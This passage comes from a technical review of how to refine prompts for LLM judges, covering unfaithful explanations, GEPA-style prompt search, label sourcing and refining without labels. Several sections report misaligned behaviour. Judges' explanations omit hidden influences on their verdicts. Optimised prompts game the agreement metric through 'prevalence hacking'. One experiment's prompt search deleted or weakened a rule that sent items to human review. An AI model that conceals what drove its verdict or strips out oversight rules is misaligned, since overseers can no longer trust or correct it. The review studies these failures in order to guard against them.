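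The argument from repetition is also weaker than it looks. The chance of seeing at least one mention can only rise with more attempts. If every attempt had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 89%, yet someone reading a single explanation would find no mention 87% of the time. The model that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, so false alarms may account for some of the rise.

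Repeated attempts would probably have helped little with GPT-4o's date tags. None of its 200 explanations of factual verdicts mentioned the date, so the true rate is probably below about 1.5%. At that rate, even 16 attempts per pair would reveal the date's influence in at most about one pair in five, unless more varied sampling made the explanations more likely to mention it. The tags also resemble metadata more than a professor's recommendation, and the metadata hints were the ones that stayed hidden.

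The reply does show that a reason can be genuine but incomplete. For someone refining a prompt, however, an omitted cause creates the same problem whether the explanation is incomplete or false. Reading several explanations of a disputed verdict takes little effort and sometimes reveals an influence that one explanation leaves out.

Some of what a model computes never appears in its output. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three open models judge solutions to mathematics problems and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity at the moment of the verdict. When people could review only 5% of the solutions, using the classifier to choose which ones caught more of the wrong solutions than using the judge's own confidence in all six tests, by a median of 7.4 percentage points. The classifier predicts errors but doesn't explain them. It also needs labelled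 solutions and access to the model's internals, and it did worse on a dataset it had not been trained on.

### Does explaining first improve the verdict?

Studies of explanation order disagree, and newer evidence suggests the benefit depends on the task. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, as judges with reasoning mode on and off. Each comparison used the same model, so differences in general ability could not explain the results.

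Reasoning helped most on mathematics and coding, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. On questions of safety and knowledge, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. The examples suggest that this is because judges usually chose the better answer with or without reasoning when it was obvious, and because reasoning brought in irrelevant considerations in some other cases. Larger models also had less to gain from reasoning, because they judged better than smaller ones without it. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend switching reasoning on only for items that need it. They studied long reasoning, which may have different effects from a two-sentence explanation, and they did not test any of the strongest models.

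Reasoning does not seem to remove hidden influences. On loan applications, Arcuschin and colleagues found as many of them in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, as in a comparable model without reasoning training. In the tests with false expert notes, longer investigations were associated with slightly more overturned verdicts for the two Claude judges, but with fewer for the open models. The Claude result does not mean that careful checking does harm, because difficult cases probably take longer and are also easier to sway.

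### Testing a suspected cause

A builder should treat the explanation as a hypothesis about the verdict and test it before editing the prompt:

1. Write down the cause that the explanation names and at least one rival, such as length, tone or a note in the input.
2. For each cause, edit the item so that only that cause changes.
3. Make a control edit of similar size that should not matter.
4. Run the unchanged judge prompt on all the versions, several times each, and take the majority verdict.
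5. Revise the prompt or the input to deal with the cause whose removal changed the verdict, then repeat the test.

Suppose the invented airline judge fails 20 replies that people passed. The reason given in every explanation is that the fee is hard to find. Every reply states the fee in its last sentence, and most of the replies are also curt. The builder tries three edits.

| Edit to the 20 replies | Replies that now pass |
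|---|---|
| Move the fee to the first sentence | 3 |
| Add a friendly greeting | 14 |
| Add a neutral sentence of the same length | 2 |

The control matters because the builder picked replies that the judge had failed, and a few of those will pass on another run by chance. Moving the fee helped hardly more than the control did, so its position was probably not the cause. The greeting made a large difference, even though the rubric tells the judge to ignore tone. Adding a sentence about where the fee should appear would have addressed the judge's explanation without fixing the fault. Repeating the instruction about tone might not help either. A more promising fix is to have the judge copy the fee from both the reply and the policy, and let a program compare the two.

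An edit can flip verdicts in both directions on a random sample of items, and how unevenly the flips split shows whether the edit had a real effect. If it had none, ten flips would split nine to one or more unevenly only about 2% of the time. The edits also need checking, because they might change more than the intended feature. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of their candidate features for this reason. An edit that makes a reply friendlier may also make it clearer, so the builder should read a few of the edited replies before concluding that tone changed the verdict.

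## Can a model rewrite the judge prompt?

A second language model, the rewriter, can carry out most of a refinement round. It reads the judge's errors and proposes a new judge prompt, which a program then tests on labelled items. Netflix's rubric tuning revises a single rubric this way each round, while other methods keep several competing prompts. Rewriting has improved judges in published tests, but the clearest gains were measured either with an older judge model or on the same items used to select the prompt.

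### Rewriting as a search over text

The judge model stays fixed and only its prompt varies. The goal is:

best prompt = the prompt that gives the highest agreement between the judge's verdicts and the labels

The builder chooses the measure of agreement, such as kappa, a rank correlation or a weighted sum like Netflix's. Nobody can test every possible prompt, so the rewriter reads the judge's errors to decide what to change. If the airline judge keeps passing replies that only point to a price list, the next prompt should probably state that this is not enough.

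Most methods follow roughly these steps:

1. Put the first prompt in a pool and score it on the validation set, the labelled items used to compare prompts.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool as the parent.
3. Run the judge with that prompt on a small batch of training items.
4. Give the rewriter the prompt, the items, the verdicts and the labels, along with any explanations and human reasons.
5. Have the rewriter describe what is wrong with the prompt and write one or more new versions.
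6. Run the new versions on the same batch and discard those that do no better than the parent.
7. Score the rest on the validation set, add them to the pool and remove the prompts that the selection rule rejects.
8. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out or several rounds bring no improvement.
9. Take the prompt with the best validation score and run it once on the held-out set.

Steps 6 and 7 partly protect the search from bad diagnoses. If an unfaithful explanation leads the rewriter to edit the wrong sentence, the edit usually fails to raise agreement, so the search drops it.

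The protection depends on having labels. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model split the rubrics for three datasets into 75 smaller criteria and clarified some of them without seeing any human labels. The judges then agreed more with each other but no more with people.

### From textual gradients to GEPA

Criticising and editing a prompt in a loop borrows from how engineers train neural networks. Training computes a gradient, which shows how to change each numerical weight to reduce the error. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) replaces the gradient with written criticism. The rewriter takes four errors at a time and describes faults in the prompt that could have caused them. It then edits the prompt to fix each fault and paraphrases the edited versions. The best four prompts go on to the next round, a procedure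 called beam search.

Pryzant and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on four classification tasks. One of them, spotting attempts to make a model break its own rules, is similar to what a safety judge does. On average, the method improved on the original prompt by 15.3%. On the rule-breaking task, carrying four prompts forward gave an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.82 for one.

Later that year, *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied rewriting to judges. Its method, AutoCalibrate, starts without a rubric and has GPT-4 infer criteria from small samples of texts with experts' scores. It keeps the sets of criteria that best match the experts' scores, shows GPT-4 the items misjudged under each set, and asks for a revision. Compared with a prompt that had no criteria, AutoCalibrate raised the rank correlation with experts from 0.578 to 0.638 on one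 set of news summaries, and from 0.493 to 0.529 on another, SummEval, where G-Eval reached 0.514. Any sensible rubric would probably have produced some of this gain.

*TextGrad* (2024) extended the analogy to systems that make several model calls, by passing criticism back from the final output to each earlier step.

The analogy between prompt rewriting and gradients is loose. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite prompts for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators. In some runs they gave the rewriter wrong answers as labels. A real gradient computed from wrong labels would point the wrong way, but accuracy did not fall significantly. Leaving the answers out lowered accuracy on only one of the three tasks. Melcer and colleagues think the rewriter mostly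 adds general advice, such as to reason step by step, and rarely learns anything from a particular question.

One of Melcer and colleagues' best prompts for the logic puzzles falsely told the model that the puzzles always have definite answers. This raised accuracy because the model had been answering "unknown" too often. They call this "prevalence hacking", and it can happen with judge prompts too. If people pass 80% of replies and the judge is too harsh, an instruction to pass anything doubtful will raise raw agreement without helping the judge recognise bad replies. Giving fail recall separate weight in the objective reduces the gain from such an instruction.

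Wrong labels would probably harm a judge more than they did in these experiments, because general advice helps a lot on puzzles and arithmetic, while a judge often lacks a specific rule that can be learned only from the labels. The validation labels, which are used to select the prompt, may matter most. In one exploratory comparison on arithmetic, putting wrong answers in the validation set as well as the training set did lower accuracy.

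### How GEPA works

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), short for Genetic-Pareto, uses an analogy with evolution instead. The method makes altered copies of prompts and uses tests to select which to keep. It differs from earlier methods mainly in what the rewriter reads and which prompts stay in the pool.

The rewriter reads traces, meaning everything the system wrote while working on an item, including its reasoning. It also gets a score and any text the evaluation produced, such as an error message from a failed program. For a judge, the trace would be its explanation and verdict, and the evaluation text could be the reason a human grader gave. Agrawal and colleagues note that explanations written by human graders can serve as feedback.

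GEPA runs a new prompt on the full validation set only if it beats its parent on the small batch. Validation still uses most of the budget. With the small model Qwen3 8B, the searches took between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per task, but reaching the best prompt required at most 737 training runs. A later variant, *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026), lets a new prompt become a parent after the small-batch test alone and postpones full validation until the pool is complete.

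GEPA's pool keeps prompts that are best on some items, even if their average is poor. The table shows invented results for three prompts for the airline judge. A 1 means the verdict matches the label.

| Prompt | Reply gives the wrong weight limit | Reply quotes last year's fee | Reply is curt but correct | Reply only points to the price list | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
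| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

A search that keeps only the prompt with the best average would keep A and discard B, the only prompt with a working rule about price lists. The rewriter would have to find that rule again. GEPA keeps B because no other prompt gets the fourth reply right. It drops C because A does at least as well on every reply and better on the third. It then picks the next parent at random, weighting each prompt by the number of replies on which it is among the best. A has three and B has two, so A becomes the parent with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. The search can now reach a prompt that handles all four replies by adding the price-list rule to A or a check against the policy to B.

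On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this pool raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3. Always editing the best prompt raised it to 54.9, and keeping the top four prompts raised it to 54.0. The tasks included answering questions from several documents and following detailed instructions, but none tested a judge.

If the fourth reply had the wrong label, prompt B would stay in the pool because it matched that label. Verdicts also vary between runs, so a prompt can be the only one to get an item right by luck. Correcting the labels and taking a majority verdict over several runs would reduce both problems.

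GEPA does not always help. On a sentiment benchmark with the model Gemma 3 27B, its prompt reached 42.0% accuracy in published results, below the original prompt's 44.6%. It is also unclear whether the rewriter should see deliberately chosen errors. *AdaGEPA* (2026) replaced GEPA's default batches with deliberately chosen items. On competition mathematics, choosing the whole batch by a simple rule gave 1.6 fewer correct answers than the default, and choosing only one item in each batch gave 0.4 fewer.

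*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) applied GEPA to the judge prompts of a customer-service system. With the original prompt, GPT-4.1-mini gave every test item the same verdict, so its kappa with GPT-4.1 was zero. With the rewritten prompt, it was 0.745, and GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.950. These figures measure agreement between models, so they suggest that the new prompt left less room for interpretation but cannot show that the verdicts were right.

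### Choosing examples instead of rewriting instructions

A program can also improve a judge prompt by choosing which labelled items to include as examples. This needs no rewriter, because the program only searches over combinations of existing text. There are 4,845 ways to choose four examples from 20 items. Because the judge infers the rule from correct verdicts instead of reading it in an instruction, examples suit standards that experts can apply but struggle to put into words. However, examples make every call longer, and if an item is mislabelled, the prompt shows the judge a wrong verdict.

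*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used this method with 30 annotated answers. Twenty served as examples, and on the other ten the judge's average match with human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Ten answers are too few to establish that gain. The judge also scored completeness less harshly, with five disagreements instead of seven, but the size of the reported bias fits a sample of 30, so this result seems to include the 20 examples.

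Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2, which chooses examples and instructions together. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA improved the average over six tasks by 12.2 points and MIPROv2 by 5.6, and GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter. They attribute GEPA's larger gain mainly to newer models being better at following instructions. For judges, the choice between the two methods probably depends on the quality of the examples, since Husain found that poor examples caused most of the faulty prompts he saw.

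### Auto-Prompt Ensemble and missing criteria

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Prompt Ensemble for LLM Judge*, start from the view that judges often fail because they overlook a criterion, even when they could apply it well. Their method leaves the original prompt alone and learns extra criteria from its failures:

1. GPT-4o judged 500 pairs of answers and disagreed with the human label on 92.
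2. For each failure, GPT-4o proposed a new criterion with a short rubric. The researchers kept it if it corrected the verdict on that pair, and allowed up to ten attempts. This gave 88 criteria.
3. They discarded criteria that barely separated the two answers, which left 40, and kept the 16 that corrected the most failures.
4. On a new pair, each of the 16 criteria casts a vote. The vote replaces the original verdict only if its margin is greater than four, which means that at least 11 criteria must agree.

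The researchers used 200 further pairs to set the margin. They then tested the unchanged criteria on six parts of RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. They left out mathematics and coding, where a judge's accuracy depends heavily on how well it can solve the problems itself.

| GPT-4o as judge | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 87.2% |
| Majority vote over fixed criteria | 87.4% |
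| Worked examples added to the prompt | 82.0% |
| New criteria in a single prompt | 86.9% |
| New criteria, vote always decides | 86.8% |
| New criteria, vote decides only with a clear margin | 90.5% |

To improve, the judge needed the margin as well as the missing criteria. Without the margin, agreement on the AlpacaEval part fell from 96.6% to 77.2%, because criteria learned from failures changed verdicts that were already right. The margin raised it to 92.8%. Most of the overall gain came from LLMBar, a test of whether answers follow their instructions, where agreement rose from 71.6% to 85.2%.

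The test is fair because the criteria came from a different dataset. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and stronger judges may overlook fewer criteria. The method also needs 16 extra judgments for each pair. The lesson for a builder who rewrites a single prompt is to run every new criterion on items that the judge already gets right.

### SPLICE and a rubric for six judges

*SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) tuned a rubric with more recent judge models. It divides the prompt into blocks, and the builder can freeze any block so the search cannot change it. One model lists what is going wrong and what is working in each block, and another proposes edits. The search keeps a small pool of prompts and reserves some places for prompts from different parents. A parent stays in the pool until a better prompt replaces it, so the best validation score can never fall.

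The judges scored chatbot answers in the HelpSteer2 dataset from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity of language and verbosity. Acharya and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each judge's scores and human scores on each criterion, then averaged the five correlations. The table gives the mean of this average over six judges, which ranged from open models with about 30 billion parameters to Claude Opus 4.6.

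| Rubric | Mean correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Written by hand | 0.555 |
| One rewriting step without criticism, best result | 0.546 |
| Repeated rewriting, one prompt kept | 0.610 |
| Repeated rewriting, four prompts kept | 0.673 |
| The same, with parents retained and places reserved | 0.674 |

Most of the benefit came from repeating the process and keeping several prompts. Retaining parents and reserving places added almost nothing to the average. A single step was risky, and one attempt left the judge Qwen3-VL-235B with a correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.614 after the full search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the highest correlation of any judge, 0.736.

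Acharya and colleagues found four main changes in the rewritten rubric:

- It marks complexity and verbosity as descriptive only, so a simple or brief answer must not lose marks in the overall score.
- It tells the judge to start high. Before giving a 3, the judge must name a specific factual error that is central to the answer, and otherwise it must give a 4.
- It replaces the description of each score with four questions: whether the answer is on topic, understands the task, is correct in substance and has a flaw that the judge can name. Each step sets a minimum score.
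- It allows two separate routes to the top overall score, one through helpfulness, correctness and coherence and one through the average.

These rules are sensible, but it is unclear which of them raised the correlation. The first and last concern the overall score, which the reported measure leaves out, so they could have helped only indirectly. The instruction to start high may also be a form of prevalence hacking if most human scores in the dataset are high. Adding each change to the original rubric separately would show which ones raise the correlation.

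The reported gain is probably too high, because the study used the same 400 items to select the rubric and to calculate the correlations. In a separate experiment on classifying sentiment, the same method raised accuracy by 5.9 points on the validation set but by only 0.1 on new items. The rise in correlation from 0.555 to 0.674 is large enough that some of it may well hold on new items, but the study has no held-out result for the judges.

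### What does the rewriter gain from explanations?

Labels show the rewriter that a verdict was wrong, and explanations can narrow down why. With only the label for the airline judge's mistake over the price list, the rewriter might add a requirement for a friendlier tone, a longer answer or a direct link. The judge's explanation points to the rubric's sentence about fees, and the expert's reason supplies the missing rule.

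Little direct evidence shows how much it helps to give the rewriter the judge's explanations. When Acharya and colleagues added written criticism to one-step rewriting on the sentiment task, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points, with overlapping margins of error. Melcer and colleagues found that asking for criticism first and then an edit beat asking directly for a new prompt on only one of their three tasks. In Netflix's comparison, the rewriter that was given messages with mismatched reasons did better, but it was also given more correctly failed messages. None of these experiments tested one rewriter on the same errors with and without the judge's explanations, though that would be simple to do.

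The gain may depend on which part of the prompt the rewriter changes. For news summaries, *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) found that refining the rubric raised the rank correlation between the judge's scores and people's from 0.166 to 0.185, while refining the task instructions raised it only to 0.168.

Higher agreement does not show that the rewriter's diagnosis was correct. The false statement about logic puzzles came from a critic that got a puzzle's answer wrong, yet the resulting prompt was still one of the best.

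### Where should a person approve the edits?

A search can remove a rule that the builder needs if following it lowers the score. Acharya and colleagues tested this with Gemma 3 27B. The model had to classify the sentiment of short texts, but a rule in its prompt required it to send any text containing "film" or "movie" to a human reviewer. The score that guided the search gave no credit for doing so. The researchers then measured how often the model followed the rule under the final prompts, and how well those prompts did on a score that gave credit for following it.

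| The rule in the prompt | Score that guided the search | Score that counts the rule | Rule obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 49.3% | 58.5% | 66.8% |
| Editable | 59.8% | 41.4% | 0% |
| Editable, with "do not edit" | 58.9% | 40.2% | 1.4% |

Telling the rewriter not to edit the rule stopped it from deleting the rule, but it still reworded the rule in 73% of the prompts it produced. Freezing the rule preserved its text but only part of its effect. The model had obeyed the rule 96.5% of the time before the search, so changes elsewhere in the prompt must have weakened its effect. The experiment covers one task and one model, and the researchers deliberately created the conflict.

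The same conflict can arise with judges when a rule is newer than the labels. Suppose the airline's lawyers decide that the judge must fail any reply that promises compensation, but the experts labelled their items before that decision. A judge that follows the rule will then agree less with the labels, so the search may favour prompts that weaken the rule. The builder should correct the affected labels and freeze the rule and the output format. They should also keep a few replies that promise compensation as a separate test, and reject any candidate prompt that leads the judge to pass one of them.

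Each search in that experiment tried more than 100 prompts, so it makes more sense for the domain expert to review the winning prompt once the search ends than to approve every version. The expert should compare it with the original sentence by sentence and check whether each new rule belongs to the standard or merely fits the labelled items. Default scores and words such as "always", "never" and "when in doubt" deserve particular suspicion. If a rule looks doubtful, the builder can remove it and see which verdicts change.

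Long prompts make this review harder. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) generates shortened versions of GEPA's prompts and keeps those that score best for their length, which would also give a reviewer less to read. If the loop keeps running on a judge in use, as it does for Kleinkop and colleagues, the expert needs to review each revision before it replaces the old prompt. For a new judge, the review should come before the run on the held-out set, because any later edit creates an untested prompt.

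## Where do labels and reasons come from when experts are scarce?

Every method described so far relies on experts, and refinement uses up their labels because an item that has shaped the prompt cannot be used in the final test. When the criteria change, experts also have to go back to items they have already labelled. Written reasons are even harder to collect. *Through the Judge's Eyes* points out that explaining a judgment takes much longer than choosing a score, that most labelling software has no place for explanations, and that it is hard to motivate raters to write them well.

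*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which three experts spent three months refining the rules for labelling Chinese policy documents, with about 500 paragraphs to label every week. Few teams building a judge have that much expert time. The others can choose more carefully what the expert labels, or partly replace the expert with reasons written by a model, recorded outcomes or signs of the judge's uncertainty.

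### Choosing which items to label

A random batch contains many items that the judge already handles well, and labelling those teaches the builder little. Zhen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization*, developed a way to pick more useful ones. They needed a judge for a health-coaching chatbot that uses data from wearable devices, and evaluating its replies took experts in health coaching. Their method starts with no labels at all and repeats these steps:

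1. Have the judge score every unlabelled item at four temperature settings (the temperature controls how random a model's output is) and on five rewordings of the item.
2. Sort the items into groups with similar content.
3. Choose a batch whose items are uncertain and come from different groups, and ask people to label it.
4. Run the judge on the items labelled so far. A model compares its scores with the labels and describes weaknesses in the prompt, and another call rewrites the prompt.

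The selection rule in step 3 combines two quantities:

uncertainty of an item = variance of its scores across temperatures + variance of its scores across rewordings

value of a batch = λ × total uncertainty of its items + (1 − λ) × diversity

Diversity is the entropy of the batch, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the batch that comes from each group. With five groups, it is 1.61 if the groups contribute equally and 0 if all items come from one group. The weight λ sets the balance between the two aims. Without the diversity term, a batch could consist of ten versions of the same confusing question.

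Zhen and colleagues tested the method on the coaching replies and on news summaries, with four models from 2024 as judges. After five rounds, people had labelled 16% of the training items, and the judge's error was as low as other sampling methods achieved with 32–50% labelled. The advantage shrank in later rounds, and in some runs the error rose again because the prompt had begun to overfit the labelled items. They therefore stop early, but they appear to have chosen the stopping point from errors on the test items, so a builder without test labels might stop at a worse point.

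The paper's pseudocode assigns the uncertainty scores at random, which contradicts the text. The random scores are probably a leftover placeholder, but if the experiments used them, diversity alone produced the gain.

If the judge makes the same mistake on an item every time, its scores do not vary, so selecting by uncertainty will miss the item and only the diversity term can bring it into a batch. The chosen items are also harder than usual, so builders still need a random sample to measure accuracy.

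Comparing several models can expose some of the mistakes that one model makes consistently. He and colleagues had six models label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions by teaching strategy, using an early version of the experts' codebook (the written rules for labelling). They measured disagreement on each remark as follows, where p is the share of models that chose each label:

disagreement = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ 6

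The result is 0 if all six models agree, 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if they choose six different labels. The researchers then took remarks on which the models strongly disagreed and tried different ways of using the experts' time. In each case, a model turned the experts' input into a new codebook, and models used it to label test items.

| What the experts did | Accuracy of the models' labels |
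|---|---|
| Labelled disputed remarks and wrote their reasons | 64.9% |
| Answered a model's questions about the rules (best setting) | 60.5% |
| Revised the codebook themselves over six months, without this method | 57.8% |

Having the experts edit a model's draft revisions also did worse than collecting labels with reasons. Experts may find it easier to explain a particular case than to state a general rule, and a model can generalise from their explanations. The first two methods took only a few hours of extra expert work, but the experts already knew the task. A team new to the task would probably need longer.

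### Reconstructing reasons from labels

Many existing datasets have labels but no reasons. *Through the Judge's Eyes* fills the gap with a model that writes out its reasoning, called a trace, before giving a score:

1. The model scores each item 16 times with the original rubric and writes a trace each time.
2. A program discards every trace that ends in a different score from the human label and keeps the first one that matches.
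3. A model reads ten of the remaining traces for each score and summarises their common steps as new task instructions.
4. A model extracts short criticisms from 50 traces for each score. A program groups similar criticisms and picks the most typical ones, and a model uses them to write a new description of that score.

The researchers tested the new prompts on eight criteria, such as the complexity of short stories and the correctness of chatbot answers. The table shows averages for four judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Kendall's tau measures each judge's agreement with people. It is roughly the share of item pairs that the judge and people rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

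| Source of the traces | Agreement with people | Agreement among the judges |
|---|---|---|
| None (original rubric) | 0.316 | 0.580 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.341 | 0.607 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.361 | 0.621 |

With DeepSeek-R1's traces, agreement with people rose slightly on all eight criteria. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.361 would mean that the judge and people order 68% of pairs the same way, up from 66%.

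In one example, people gave a story 2 out of 5 for complexity, while Claude gave it 1 and DeepSeek gave it 3. The original rubric described a 2 only as a somewhat simple story with few elaborate elements. The new rubric added that the elements are "underdeveloped, fragmented, or disconnected", and both judges then gave the story a 2.

A trace that reaches the human's score need not resemble the human's reasoning. If a rater gives a story a 2 because its characters are flat, a trace that reaches a 2 based on the abrupt ending will also pass the filter, and the new rubric may then penalise abrupt endings. Sixteen attempts also make the filter easy to pass. A model that picked scores from 1 to 5 at random would match the label at least once for 97% of items (1 − 0.8¹⁶).

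The researchers accept that a matching trace is only "more likely (but not guaranteed)" to approximate human thinking. They argue that even imperfect traces are useful if they bring judges closer to people, and the results on held-out items support that. But these results do not show that matching the label matters. The original rubrics were vague, so a rubric based on all the traces, matching or not, might have helped as much. The main experiments do not include that comparison.

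The filter also drops any item for which none of the 16 traces reaches the human label. The model's standard probably differs most from the human one on those items, so the new rubric is built without the examples that would correct it most. The researchers suggest showing raters several traces and asking them to pick the one closest to their own thinking. That would take less effort than writing reasons and would test the objection directly, but they did not try it in this study. Raters might also adopt a plausible reason that they had not thought of themselves.

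### Recorded outcomes and AutoRefine

Some work produces labels as a by-product. For example, when an AI agent changes a program, the tests pass or fail, and the developers merge or abandon the change. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) uses these outcomes at Meta to refine AI judges of code changes.

Outcomes can mislead in two ways. A change may fail a test that the judge never sees, or developers may abandon it for a reason unrelated to the code, such as a duplicate. A prompt fitted to such labels would learn noise. Meijer had the same problem with hospital billing codes and removed the doubtful cases by hand. AutoRefine gives that job to a second model, the teacher:

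1. The teacher reads exactly what the judge will read, plus the outcome. If it can explain the outcome from that material, it keeps the label and writes a justification. Otherwise it abstains, and the item drops out of the training set. It may also correct a label, but it did so for only 2 of 512 changes.
2. The judge gives verdicts on the remaining items.
3. For each disagreement, a rewriter compares the judge's reasoning with the label and the teacher's justification, and proposes edits to the prompt.
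4. Another call applies the edits and keeps the prompt below a maximum length.
5. After at most five rounds, a validation set that the teacher has not filtered determines which prompt wins.

Every new reason to fail a change must come with a reason to pass one. For example, the rewriter might add "Fail a change that only moves slow work elsewhere" together with "Pass it if the moved work now runs less often". The rule is meant to stop the judge from drifting towards rejecting everything. It balances only the number of reasons, so one broad reason to fail can still outweigh several narrow reasons to pass. Shahidi and colleagues did not test the loop without the rule, so its effect is unknown.

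They first tested the loop without the teacher, using labels they could trust. These labels were test results from an agent's attempts at programming tasks. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, received each change and the correct solution, but not the tests. It scored five weighted checks, and a threshold turned the total into a pass or a fail. The held-out set had 85 tasks, 13 of which the agent had failed.

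| Judge prompt | Fail recall | Pass recall | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Original, with the threshold tuned on the training set | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Refined | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Tuning the threshold caught more failures but rejected many more good changes, so a stricter threshold could not match the refined prompt. Even with the best threshold for the test set, the original prompt would have reached a pi of only 0.42. The refined judge caught about two more of the 13 failures and wrongly failed about four fewer of the 72 good changes. The 95% interval for the gain over the tuned threshold excludes zero, but the researchers ran the refinement only once.

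#### When the teacher abstains

The researchers brought in the teacher when they removed the correct solution from the judge's input. The refined judge then reached a pi of only 0.35 on the validation set and caught 5 of the set's 13 failures. On the same set, the teacher accepted all 72 passes but abstained on 12 of the 13 failures. Its explanation for all 12 was that the code looked correct and the fault showed up only in the hidden tests.

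Engineers had the same difficulty when two teams reviewed 56 tasks for about five minutes each, without knowing the outcomes. One team failed to recognise 23 of the 25 failures on which the teacher had abstained as incorrect, and the other missed 22. But each team also missed 10 of the 11 failures that the teacher had kept and explained. The review shows that these failures are hard to see, but not that the teacher can distinguish visible faults from invisible ones.

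The teacher may also label failures inexplicable too readily. It could explain only one of the 13 failures, but the judge caught five, so at least four of those were failures the teacher considered inexplicable. The judge was probably not just guessing, because a pi of 0.35 implies that it wrongly failed about five good changes. That means about half its fail verdicts were right, although only 15% of the changes were failures.

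To measure how well the teacher removes wrong labels, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random on 185 changes by an agent that makes code run faster. The teacher set aside 13 of the 24 merged changes now marked as abandoned, but only 16 of the 73 changes correctly marked as abandoned. The share of wrong labels fell modestly, from 24.9% to 20.4%. The teacher missed most of the errors in the other direction, keeping 19 of the 22 abandoned changes now marked as merged, because a model can nearly always find something to justify a pass. On the tasks with hidden tests, the share of wrong labels fell from 25.2% to 14.0%, but dropping every fail label would have worked as well.

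On real outcomes, the teacher abstained on 60% of the changes that developers abandoned after a review, 32% of those abandoned as drafts and 5.5% of merged changes. Reviewers' comments partly support these choices. Where reviewers explained why a change was abandoned, the reason was a problem visible in the code for 13 of the 19 changes that the teacher had kept. The same was true for 14 of the 38 on which it had abstained, so it discarded a useful label in those 14 cases. For most of the other 24, abstaining was right, because reviewers gave reasons such as duplicates or a program that closes old changes.

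A high abstention rate is also a sign that the judge needs better inputs more than a better prompt. Meta has since used the loop to recalibrate a judge after the agent it evaluates changed. Outcomes probably work best as labels for changes made by agents, because people more often abandon their own changes for reasons of scope or process. Asking reviewers to note why they reject a change would take little effort and improve the labels.

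### Refining without any labels

Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, use no labels at all. Two things replace them: the judge's inconsistency and its criticism of its own verdicts. The method works on pairs of answers:

1. The judge compares each pair in both orders. If it chooses the same answer twice, that verdict stands.
2. If it contradicts itself, a general prompt generates a new judge prompt for that pair, and the judge tries again.
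3. The judge then rates its own reasoning and writes tips for future prompts.
4. After every four such pairs, the model adds the tips to the general prompt.

The table shows GPT-4.1's results on VLRewardBench, which has 1,247 pairs of answers to questions about images. The last row is for TextGrad, which used 20 labelled pairs to improve the prompt.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct in both orders | Relative cost |
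|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 62.9% | 52.9% | 1 |
| New prompts for inconsistent pairs only | 67.6% | 64.8% | 3.9 |
| New prompts for every pair | 74.5% | 64.6% | 10.9 |
| TextGrad with 20 labelled pairs | 73.0% | 61.5% | 4.4 |

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. With the fixed prompt, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in both orders on 999 pairs, and 340 of those verdicts were wrong. The selective version does not recheck consistent verdicts, so its accuracy could not exceed 72.7% even if it judged every inconsistent pair correctly. TextGrad exceeded 72.7% with 20 labels.

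Updating on every pair does reach the consistent mistakes, but nobody can tell without labels whether it corrects them. It raised accuracy on the consistent pairs in VLRewardBench from 66.0% to 73.4%, but lowered it on those in a second benchmark from 86.4% to 84.6%.

*Agreement Without Alignment* points to a similar limit, since clearer rubrics made judges agree more with each other but no more with people. It used disagreement among five judges to decide which parts of a rubric to clarify. On news summaries, clarifying randomly chosen parts instead barely affected agreement among the judges, and agreement with experts was, if anything, slightly higher than after the targeted edits. When a criterion has two possible readings, a model can pick one and write it down clearly, but it cannot determine which one the experts meant. He et al. report that two automatic prompt optimisers, run without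 expert labels, produced codebooks that did worse than the unrevised one.

These results are consistent if the judges in the image benchmark often had the knowledge they needed but failed to apply it. A judge can correct a miscount of cups in a picture by looking more carefully, but whether a summary is relevant enough for a 4 depends on someone's standard. Disagreement between judges still helps find unclear criteria, which a few expert labels can then clarify.

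### When experts disagree

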